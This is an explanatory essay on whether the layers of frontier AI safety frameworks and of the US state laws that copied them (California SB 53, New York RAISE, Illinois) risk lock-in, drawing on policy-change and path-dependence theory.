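# Which Layers of an AI Safety Framework Are Most Prone to Lock-in

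## Frontier AI safety frameworks and what lock-in would mean

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models states how it will test them for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to write such a document and follow it, and the European Union has built a code of practice around the same idea.

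Companies wrote the first frameworks in 2023, with almost no experience of the risks they were trying to manage, so some people fear that an early guess at the right design will become permanent. Others find this fear odd because companies and legislatures keep rewriting the frameworks. That reply is easier to assess once we know what a framework contains and which parts have changed.

### What a framework contains

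*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks in which developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, calls this an "if-then" structure. It is attractive because a company can plan for a danger that does not exist yet without paying for safeguards before it needs them.

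A company starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible route from an AI system to a disaster (say, a novice who uses a chatbot's advice to make a biological weapon). It works out which ability would make that route possible and records it as a capability threshold. It then tests whether the model has that ability, which is difficult because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Testers therefore try to draw out the full ability by training away refusals or giving the model tools. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards and then makes another judgment about whether they are good enough to go ahead.

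METR, the research organization that introduced the concept in 2023, has compared the policies of twelve companies. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* breaks them down into nine elements. The table shows that edition's counts beside METR's March 2025 counts for the same companies.

| Element | What the developer writes down | Policies with it, March 2025 | Policies with it, December 2025 |
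|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would call for stronger safeguards | 9 | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the trained model | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on what users can do with the model | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 7 | 8 |
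| Full capability elicitation | How it will avoid underestimating the model | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When it will test | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside and outside the company | 10 | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the policy | 12 | 12 |

OpenAI's policy shows how several of these fit together. The company must have safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" capability level. If a model reaches "Critical", the company needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

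Three of the twelve documents (those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) would not quite meet Zhang and colleagues' strict definition, since METR found no capability thresholds in them. It is more useful here to define a frontier safety framework more loosely, as a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models.

The steady counts are weaker evidence than they appear that the frameworks' design has settled. In August 2024, METR drew its nine elements from three policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It then checked whether nine more companies had them. This method can detect a missing element but is much less likely to detect a new one, because an original addition by a company would not change any row of the table.

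### From company promise to statute

The main events came quickly:

- **September 2023.** Anthropic put the first such policy into effect, and Anthropic (2023) described it as a public commitment that would "evolve over time".
- **Late 2023.** OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework.
- **May 2024.** Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined them later.
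- **July 2025.** The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appeared, a voluntary text that developers can follow to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.
- **September 2025.** California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.
- **December 2025.** New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
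- **July 2026.** Illinois followed with SB 315, a law on the California and New York model with a yearly independent audit added, as Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported from the signing.

The Illinois duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start only in January 2028. Even so, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature cited company practice as part of its reason for acting, describing the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice that not every developer follows well enough. Publishing a type of document that one company tried out in 2023 is now a legal duty,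 so whether anyone can still change that type of document matters more than it did.

### Parameters, architecture and problem framing

Asking whether anyone can still change a framework is too coarse, because some of its decisions have much more depending on them than others. It helps to sort the decisions into layers on that basis.

A parameter is a value or list that someone can change without redesigning the rule around it. Capability thresholds are the standard example. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the wording METR quoted in March 2025, Anthropic would judge the threshold by comparing a would-be attacker who had the model with one who had only the online resources of 2023. The shorter definition quoted in the December edition no longer mentions that comparison. The edit may well change which models cross the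 threshold, but crossing it still triggers stronger safeguards.

Architecture is the design of the rules themselves, meaning what triggers a duty, when it falls due and who judges whether the developer has met it. Under SB 53 a developer must publish a transparency report before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. The duty falls due at release. A model that a company uses only among its own staff therefore calls for no such report, however capable it is. (The law does not ignore internal use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from it, by default every three months.)

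Problem framing is a deeper layer, made up of an account of which harms matter and what causes them, and the vocabulary used to describe them. SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it ties to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people could injure far more than 50 of them and still fall outside the definition, because there is no single incident and giving bad medical advice is not among the listed kinds of conduct.

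The Frontier Model Forum argues that frameworks suit risks that are severe, credible, possibly irreversible and made materially worse by the AI model, because a company may not be warned in time to react. Most AI harms fail at least one of those conditions, and companies can handle them through ordinary risk management. That seems a fair case for a separate document on disasters, but companies can choose a different scope. Cohere's framework, for example, covers child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

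In SB 53, deeper layers are harder to change because more of the statute depends on them. A developer can change a capability threshold by editing its own document, because the statute leaves those thresholds to the developer. To make transparency reports due at some moment other than release, the legislature would have to write a new trigger and rework the disclosures attached to the old one. To change the law's purpose, it would have to reopen nearly the whole statute. SB 53 defines a "frontier AI framework" as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and it also uses the term "catastrophic risk" to define which incidents developers must report, which false statements it forbids and which employee warnings it protects.

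The boundaries between layers are not always clear. The figure of 50 people is part of the framing but works like a parameter. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its examples of catastrophe, so California set a far lower bar while still counting deaths and dollars. Lists of risks are also hard to classify. Between METR's two editions, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. These are best treated as parameter changes, since each company kept the rest of its framework and continued to look for severe harm. Starting to count slow, diffuse harms would change the framing, even if it required editing only one line.

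### When lasting becomes lock-in

Suppose that in 2035 California's transparency report still falls due at release. What would that tell anyone?

The rule may have lasted because it works, if most of the danger does begin at release. It may also have lasted through neglect, if no legislator has looked at the section since 2025, and then somebody could fix it fairly easily once they noticed. Or developers, auditors and state agencies may all agree that some other moment would be better, but have built their contracts, staffing and reporting systems around release, and nobody is willing to bear the cost of changing them. Only this last case is lock-in, where the cost of switching keeps a rule in place even if those bound by it would prefer another.

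The statute would read the same in all three cases. So the age of a rule is poor evidence of lock-in, and so is the number of companies that share it. A convincing case would have to identify the cost of switching and show that people who want a different rule are putting up with the present one because of that cost. (Why such costs might be higher for some layers than for others is a matter for theories of policy change.)

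Lock-in is easier to disprove than to prove, because a rule that has been changed was not locked in. Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report the company's main argument that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. They also report that the change lost Anthropic some people's trust, though this did not prevent the switch. Conditions for halting are among METR's nine elements, so Anthropic was able to remove a fairly deep part of the standard design from its own policy.

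Williams and Freund regret the loss of the pause commitment but welcome the willingness to revise. "The industry shouldn't settle prematurely on a specific approach," they write. This concern is close to lock-in but differs from it, because a company can settle on an approach too early and still find it easy to change later.

Those who doubt that lock-in is a problem can point to further evidence of revision. All twelve companies in METR's comparison say they will update their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and the company's update log lists two new versions in April. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. Statutes have also changed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act and three months later, before it had come into force, signed an amendment that repealed and replaced its main article, according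 to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

This record shows that these documents can change, but counting versions doesn't distinguish between kinds of edit. One of Anthropic's April updates let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, request outside review of its risk reports. That affects the architecture. Version 3.0 also redefined a threshold for automated AI research, which is a parameter. Meanwhile, Anthropic (2026) still introduced the policy as its framework for mitigating "catastrophic risks", the term it had used in 2023. If parameters change often and framing rarely does, a long list of revisions may not address the concern that the framing is locked in.

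California's SB 53 similarly schedules reviews for some of its definitions but not others. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which models and companies the law covers. SB 53 does not require the department to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", though the legislature can amend it at any time. If that definition is unchanged in ten years, the reason could be lock-in, or it could be that nobody reviewed it.

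## Why some layers are harder to change than others

Political scientists have long asked why governments adjust some parts of a policy every year and leave others alone for a generation. They studied budgets, welfare and forests rather than AI, but their theories give us reason to expect a framework's problem framing to change less often than its parameters. Some of the cases they found suggest that this pattern may not always hold.

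### Settings, instruments and goals

Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, divides a policy into three parts. A government that wants to ease the money troubles of the elderly (the goal) might choose an old-age pension (the instrument) and then decide how much it pays (the setting). Hall calls a change of setting "first-order" and a change of instrument "second-order". In a "third-order" change, the goals, instruments and settings all change together. Settings, instruments and goals correspond roughly to parameters, architecture and problem framing.

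Hall applied the scheme to British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. Settings changed at least once a year, in the budget. Instruments changed less often, and Hall looks at three cases. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced its limits on bank lending with a system that relied on interest rates, but the money supply grew by 60 percent in 1972–73 and the government brought limits back. In 1976 the Treasury began to cap departments' spending in cash, after an overspend of £4.9 billion that no published plan could account for. In the early 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government gradually gave up its strict targets for monetary growth. Officials drove all three changes, mostly because the old method had stopped working, and outside groups had little say.

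The goals changed only once. For most of the postwar period, British governments followed the ideas of John Maynard Keynes and used taxes and spending to hold down unemployment. By the early 1980s they had turned to monetarism, making inflation the priority and trying to control it through the money supply. Hall calls each of these sets of ideas a "policy paradigm", meaning an account of what the problem is and which goals and tools make sense. People find a paradigm hard to question because it is "embedded in the very terminology" they use at work.

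The Keynesian paradigm in Britain began to break down when inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, which Keynesian theory could neither predict nor explain. Forecasts went wrong, and so did the policies that relied on them. Governments responded with wage and price controls, although Keynesian policy had appealed partly because it managed the economy without that kind of interference. Politicians then stopped trusting the Treasury. Members of Parliament made it release its secret economic model, and newspapers, brokers and new research institutes began to dispute its conclusions. Thatcher took up monetarism partly as a weapon against rivals, won the 1979 election and put monetarists into key posts. Most British economists were still Keynesians at the time, so politicians were not following a change of mind among experts.

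Hall found that the smaller changes did not add up to the large one. If AI policy works the same way, Anthropic could publish many more versions of its policy without getting closer to a new account of which harms matter. But Britain did change its goals in about a decade, even with a civil service known for being closed and hierarchical. This is a single case, and Hall expects paradigms to have the most influence where policy is technical and the same officials run it for many years. AI safety is technical, but few people have regulated it for long.

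### What people will and won't give up

Whereas Hall classified policy itself, the political scientist Paul Sabatier classified the beliefs of the people who fight over it. The resulting theory, the Advocacy Coalition Framework, dates from the 1980s, and scholars have applied, criticized and revised it ever since (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025, *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*). It divides beliefs into three levels (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012). Deep core beliefs are basic values, policy core beliefs apply those values to a particular field, and secondary beliefs concern narrow matters such as which measure to use.

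In AI policy, someone's deep core might include a view about how far governments should restrain private companies. Their policy core might include the belief that AI law should concentrate on disasters. Where exactly to set a threshold would be a secondary matter. People use these beliefs to filter what they hear, so a new test result might easily change someone's mind about a threshold without changing their view of what the law is for. People can also give way on secondary matters to protect the beliefs they care about more.

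The theory works best in fields where the sides have had time to form. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, expect beliefs in a new field to be "fluid, fragmented, and incoherent", because people have not yet worked out how their general views apply to the details. They recognize a new field by three signs: the issue has only just reached the political agenda, little or no policy exists, and it isn't clear which level of government should deal with it. Frontier AI seems to be leaving that stage. Several governments have legislated, but California's law is little more than a year old. If Ingold and colleagues are right about new fields, the framing may be easier to change now than after people have spent a decade defending it.

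### When the deepest level does not move last

Howlett and Cashore (2007) argue in *Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics* that goals don't always change last and don't always need an outside shock to change, though a reader of Hall could easily conclude that they do. They criticize Hall's three levels for mixing up a policy's ends and means, and they separate the two at every level, which gives six components. In forest policy, the ends run from a broad goal (protecting the environment) through a formal objective (saving a species' habitat) to a specific requirement (how large the protected zones along streams must be). The means run from a general preference for coercion or persuasion, through a particular tool such as a tax incentive, to the details of how officials apply it.

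These components can change at different speeds and in an unexpected order. Cashore and Howlett (2007), in *Punctuating Which Equilibrium?*, compared the rules for federal and private forests in the US Pacific Northwest, which shared the same region, population and problem. On federal land, long-standing objectives forced a major change in the logging rules because the old rules no longer protected endangered species. The institutions that governed private land had no such mechanism. Cashore and Howlett call the federal arrangement "thermostatic" because its fixed objectives drive changes in the rules, just as a thermostat switches the heating on and off to maintain a set temperature.

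A deep layer that stays fixed can cause a shallower one to change, and this could happen in a safety framework. If a company or state really held to the goal of preventing catastrophe, it would have to keep tightening its thresholds and safeguards as models improved. Nobody should count it as a fault that the goal stayed the same.

Other cases in Howlett and Cashore contradict Hall more directly. In the European Union, Canada and Australia, small changes to farm policy accumulated over two decades until the whole approach had changed. Some governments reorganized their welfare programs to make them more efficient and ended up with a new goal, getting claimants into work. Howlett and Cashore conclude that the direction of a change matters more than its size. Raising a threshold one year and lowering it the next leaves a policy where it was, but ten small edits that each drop one risk from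 a framework's list could change the framework's purpose.

Howlett and Cashore describe most of these cases in a sentence or two and don't say how common each pattern is. I think the cases are good evidence that the deepest level doesn't always change last, but weak evidence about what usually happens.

 Depth is still a sensible first guess about what will be hard to change, but a guess like that needs a mechanism behind it.

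### What makes switching expensive

The economist Brian Arthur describes one such mechanism in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else uses it too, even if it isn't the better side. After that, offering individual drivers a small reward to switch will not make them do so.

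In Arthur's model, a buyer prefers technology B to technology A by an amount d, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds s to its value. The buyer will still choose A once A's lead in buyers is greater than d/s. If d is 10 and s is 2, a lead of six is enough. From then on everyone chooses A, including people who prefer B, and every purchase lengthens the lead. Buyers arrive in random order, so early luck can determine which technology wins. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo the result.

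Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, carried the argument over to laws and institutions. Pierson starts from four things that, on Arthur's account, make an option more attractive the longer people use it:

- Coordination gains: the option is worth more to each user when others use it too.
- Learning: people get better at working with it.
- Set-up costs: having paid to start, people find it cheaper to carry on than to start again with something else.
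- Expectations: people back the option they think others will back.

All four are easy to find in AI regulation. A developer that operates in several states has less work to do if their rules match. Its staff learn how to write the reports, and it spends money setting up a testing team. A legislator drafting a new bill may copy California's wording, expecting other states to do the same.

Pierson thinks it is misleading to call the money already spent a sunk cost, as people often do. Economists use that term for money that can't be recovered and should be ignored when deciding what to do next. The investments that matter here are still paying off. A team that knows the present rules saves its company money every year, and the company would have to retrain it if the rules changed.

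In politics, rules can also be hard to change because some people can block changes. Some decisions in the European Union need unanimity, and amending the US Constitution takes several supermajorities. Pierson points out that politicians often make rules hard to reverse on purpose, because their rivals may win the next election. This differs from the problem on Arthur's island, where every driver might prefer the other side of the road and still not switch. When a party with a veto keeps a rule that everybody else wants to replace, only the others are locked in, because that party likes the rule.

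Timing makes change even harder, because the burden of switching usually comes now and the benefit comes later, often to someone else. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances. Stockman refused to waste political capital on a problem that would arise in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem."

Some economists doubt that harmful lock-in is common. Pierson responds to two of them, Liebowitz and Margolis, who argue that it is unfair to call a result inefficient if people chose as well as they could with what they knew. They add that investors will usually pay to reach a better option when it is obvious. The first argument seems fair to the companies that wrote frameworks in 2023, but it doesn't help anyone stuck with a bad one. The second depends on markets, where someone who invents a better product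 can patent it and raise money. It is harder to apply to a better definition of catastrophic risk, which nobody can patent.

Governments have one advantage over markets in that they can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson gives the example of Britain's adoption of the metric system, but warns against expecting much from this power, because that switch was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was coordinating it.

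### A toy example with six jurisdictions

An example with made-up numbers shows how much can depend on coordination. Six jurisdictions all use rule A, which is worth 10 to each of them. Rule B would be worth 15. Each jurisdiction also gains c for every other jurisdiction with the same rule, perhaps because companies can comply more easily and regulators can share their work.

A jurisdiction that stays on A with the other five gets 10 + 5c. If it switches alone, it gets 15, because no other jurisdiction shares its new rule. It therefore gains by switching alone only if 15 > 10 + 5c, or c < 1.

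| Value of c | Everyone stays on A | One switches to B alone | Everyone uses B | Does a lone switch pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 20 | No difference |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 25 | No |

(The columns show what each jurisdiction gets, except that the third shows only the one that switches.)

At c = 2, all six governments can agree that B is better and still keep A. Even with a bonus of 4 for switching, a government that switched alone would get 19, less than the 20 it gets by keeping A. If four switched at the same time, each would get 21, and the other two would soon follow. Three would be too few, because each would get only 19.

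The tipping value is the advantage of B divided by the number of other jurisdictions, here 5/5 = 1. With 25 other jurisdictions it would fall to 0.2, so each jurisdiction that copies a rule makes it harder for any one of them to leave. If switching also meant a one-off loss of 3, the tipping value would drop to 0.4, and switching alone would no longer be worthwhile even at c = 0.5. If B were worth 30, however, the tipping value would rise to 4. Jurisdictions should therefore eventually abandon a bad enough rule, as long as they can tell how bad it is.

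These numbers show that c matters, but they are not a forecast, because real jurisdictions differ in size and seldom agree on which rule is better. The value of c probably differs between layers.

A shared definition, such as what counts as a catastrophic risk, is more useful when other states use it too. The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* gives the similar example of railway gauge, which benefits a railway more when connecting lines use the same one. If one state changed its definition, a developer might have to classify the same event in two ways, regulators could no longer compare their incident figures, and lawyers would get less help from how other states had interpreted the term.

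A list of evaluations is easier to change than a definition. If New York wanted an extra test for cyberattack skills, a developer could run it and keep sending California the old results. The extra test costs money, but it doesn't make the other tests less useful. So c should be higher for definitions than for evaluation lists.

There are exceptions in both directions. Evaluation lists have some coordination value, since results are easier to compare when everyone runs the same tests. And some changes to a definition are easy. If one state lowered its threshold from 50 casualties to 20, a developer could use the lower number everywhere and still catch every incident covered by the other states' definitions. Counting slow harms spread over millions of people would be a bigger change, because it would require a different kind of evidence.

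### Four questions to ask of each layer

These theories suggest four questions for anyone who wants to know how easily a layer could become locked in.

1. Who can change it? A company can rewrite its own policy, while a statute needs a legislature, and each additional person whose consent is necessary is another chance for a veto.
2. What else depends on it? If other rules, contracts or staff training rely on the present version, someone has to redo them as well.
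3. How many other texts copy it? In the toy example, more copies meant that a lone switch paid less, at least where matching had any value.
4. Would anyone notice that it had gone wrong? People won't pay to replace a rule that seems to be working.

Pierson argues that politics has nothing like prices by which people can judge how they are doing, and that people tend to take in facts that fit their existing beliefs and filter out the rest. A mistaken belief can therefore last a long time even if no one defends it.

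Britain's Keynesians had figures for inflation and unemployment that anyone could read, whatever theory they held. A safety law may not produce similarly independent evidence about whether its own framing is right. Incident reports under SB 53 depend partly on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so they could stay reassuringly few while AI systems did serious but slower, more scattered harm. The state would then have to learn about that harm from other sources.

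## How company frameworks were copied into law

California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier AI framework" as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." California wrote the definition, and the other two states adopted it within ten months. A company could once redefine its framework on its own, but changing the legal definition in all three states would now require each legislature to amend its law.

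### What California kept

SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. Comparing them with METR's nine elements of company practice gives a rough idea of what the legislature kept and left out. Five of the nine elements appear plainly in AGORA's text of the statute: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards, accountability and updating. Conditions for halting deployment appear in a weaker form. A developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but it doesn't have to name any finding that would stop the release.

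SB 53 doesn't require the other three elements, which are conditions for halting development, an explanation of how the company will draw out a model's full abilities, and a timetable for its tests. But the legislature added some topics that METR doesn't count separately, including the response to safety incidents and the risks from a company's internal use of its own models.

California therefore requires a framework to cover ten topics but leaves most of the commitments to the companies. A developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, which it can do even if its thresholds are very lax. New York's version is a little more demanding because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics.

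Companies could easily withdraw promises that had not become law. Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause without anyone's permission because no state had required developers to make one. New York came closest to requiring something similar with an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited developers from deploying high-risk models, but legislators removed that provision.

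### Nine texts compared

That piece of New York's history comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The report compares nine texts on frontier AI as they stood in June 2026. Six are state bills: the three that became law, California's earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments companies made in Seoul, and Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law. CSIS chose that proposal over the internal policies of Google and OpenAI because Anthropic wrote it for legislators, while the states were debating their bills.

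All nine texts contain the same four obligations. A developer must have a safety framework, publish it (sometimes with parts blacked out), assess the risks of its models and take steps to reduce them. The differences are about scope:

- **Who has duties.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. Illinois and Michigan add auditors, and SB 1047 would have reached companies that provide computing power.
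- **Which models count.** The EU sets a lower compute threshold than the American bills do, and its AI Office can also designate a smaller model.
- **Which risks count.** Every American bill includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes, and most add loss of control. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.
- **How bad an event must be.** The American bills look for mass casualties or very large financial losses, while the EU counts a wider range of harm.

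CSIS sums this up as agreement on how to govern a model and disagreement on what to govern. The agreement among the nine texts is weaker evidence that a design is right than agreement among nine separate inquiries would be. CSIS notes that many of the same people worked on the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. The same few companies also commented on nearly all the texts.

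Most of the disagreement is between Europe and America, or between enacted laws and bills that failed or haven't passed. The three enacted state laws share a compute threshold, a revenue test and a definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California also require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

The three states mostly changed details. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while the other two allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois requires some summaries to be machine-readable. The only large structural change is the independent audit in Illinois. States seem to have felt free to alter deadlines and fines while copying the definitions word for word, which fits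 the expectation that a shared definition is worth more to each state than a shared deadline or fine.

### Did California's text lock in the others?

CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved closer to it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

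New York is the strongest example of possible lock-in. Its legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, then replaced it with something close to California's law, so some legislators probably preferred a different rule from the one they now have. But lock-in also requires that the drawbacks of differing from California kept them from choosing it, and ordinary bargaining explains the record at least as well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed it only after the legislature had agreed to changes. According to CSIS, industry fought several of the provisions that New York dropped. The governor's veto power and industry opposition could have produced the same result even if California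 had never legislated.

Illinois is evidence against a strong lock-in effect. It adopted an audit requirement after California and New York had each considered and rejected one. A state can evidently add a substantial duty to California's text, but no state using that text has yet replaced its account of which harms matter.

### Who can change which text

The table sets out who has the power to amend each kind of text.

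| Text | Who can change it | What they can change | What lies beyond their reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's framework | The company | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and voluntary promises | Topics and definitions set by statute |
| The EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, together with developers who sign | Detailed steps for complying with the AI Act | The duties in the Act itself |
| The AI Act's compute threshold | The European Commission, by delegated act | The threshold and the criteria for designating models | The Act's definition of systemic risk |
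| New York's regulations | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Extra duties to report or publish information | The definitions in the RAISE Act |
| A state statute | The legislature and the governor | Anything in that statute | The laws of other states |

Companies have the easiest route to changing a framework. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. On a plain reading, a company could loosen a safeguard, release a model a week later and publish its reasons two weeks after that. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework, but the company decides what the framework contains.

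The European arrangement has more layers. The AI Act gives developers of the most capable models four broadly worded duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Code sets out the details, and the Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging its review. A developer that dislikes a new version can decline to sign it and show compliance with the Act in another way. Article 51 lets the Commission update the compute threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Changing the meaning of "systemic risk" would require amending the Act itself.

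New York has given an agency more freedom than California or Illinois has. Under the text published by the New York State Legislature, the new office may write rules to carry out the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly require a report on a model before anyone outside the company can use it, which would change part of the architecture without a legislative vote, but it could not redefine catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 contains no general power of this kind, and neither do the main provisions of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

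An early draft of SB 53 included another way to cover smaller developers, which CSIS regards as a less flexible version of the EU's power to designate smaller models. If smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature a proposal for addressing it. Covering those developers would still have required a new law, so when California dropped the clause, it gave up a source of advice rather than a real power to designate developers.

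Legislatures can change any part of their statutes, but someone has to raise the issue first. New York and Illinois require broader reviews than California, whose review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's office must report every year from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do so from 2029. Both reports must include any recommended updates to the law as a whole, so either agency could tell legislators that the definition of catastrophic risk is too narrow. An earlier bill, summarized in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have required a state department to review definitions and standards specifically. The enacted requirement is broader, but the agency could more easily meet it with a report that recommends nothing.

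Rules can also change by cross-reference. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, but must withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule becomes weaker than California's. Illinois has a similar system, but a federal rule qualifies there only if it also requires equivalent independent audits. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have accepted a developer's agreement to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. Under a clause like that, an EU revision could change a company's obligations in Illinois without a vote by the state's legislators.

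A company can still do more than the law requires, such as covering extra risks or publishing reports earlier. But it can't replace a required approach with a different one on its own. If a developer came to think that release reports were useless and monthly reports were better, it would have to produce both. The statutes therefore make a new design more work to try, because the company must keep the old one as well. This applies mainly to architecture and framing, since companies still set most of the parameters.

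### One document for the law and another for the company

OpenAI responded to the new laws by publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's legal framework in California and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code, and it uses the laws' definitions and compute thresholds. The older Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) describes the older document as the foundation of its approach and the new one as an application of the relevant parts to particular legal duties. Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and the Responsible Scaling Policy for its voluntary commitments.

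There is a good case for this. SB 53 penalizes a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so every additional promise in the legal document is another promise that could lead to a fine. A company with only one document would have a reason to keep it cautious and vague. With two, it can try out a new kind of threshold in the voluntary policy, find that it doesn't work and abandon it without breaking the law. (OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason. It says that the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science and reflect practices that are still evolving.)

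The promises a company is freest to improve are also the hardest to enforce. SB 53 may still cover them in part, because it also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company could violate this rule by claiming in a voluntary policy to be running tests it had never run, but probably not by merely changing its mind about a future promise.

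It is less clear whether the legal document will become out of date. OpenAI has promised to assess it at least every 12 months, taking account of new laws, more capable models, better safeguards and changes in industry practice. The company's legal team oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. This process is reasonable, but no statute requires a company to copy improvements from its voluntary policy into its legal one. A legal team responsible for compliance may see little reason to add promises the law doesn't require.

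OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework suggests that law can also shape company frameworks. It includes harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU Code covers and the American laws do not, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. European regulation seems to have led OpenAI to add a category close to the old one back into its published policies. However, OpenAI sets out three capability levels each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring a model after release may suit this risk better than testing it beforehand.

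Anthropic's many policy versions show how easily it can rewrite its voluntary commitments, but they are poor evidence of how often it will rewrite the separate document that the law enforces. OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is only six months old, so nobody can yet tell whether it will keep up with the Preparedness Framework. A useful test will be whether the next significant change to the Preparedness Framework appears in the legal document by the following yearly assessment.

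### What Congress might fix or reopen

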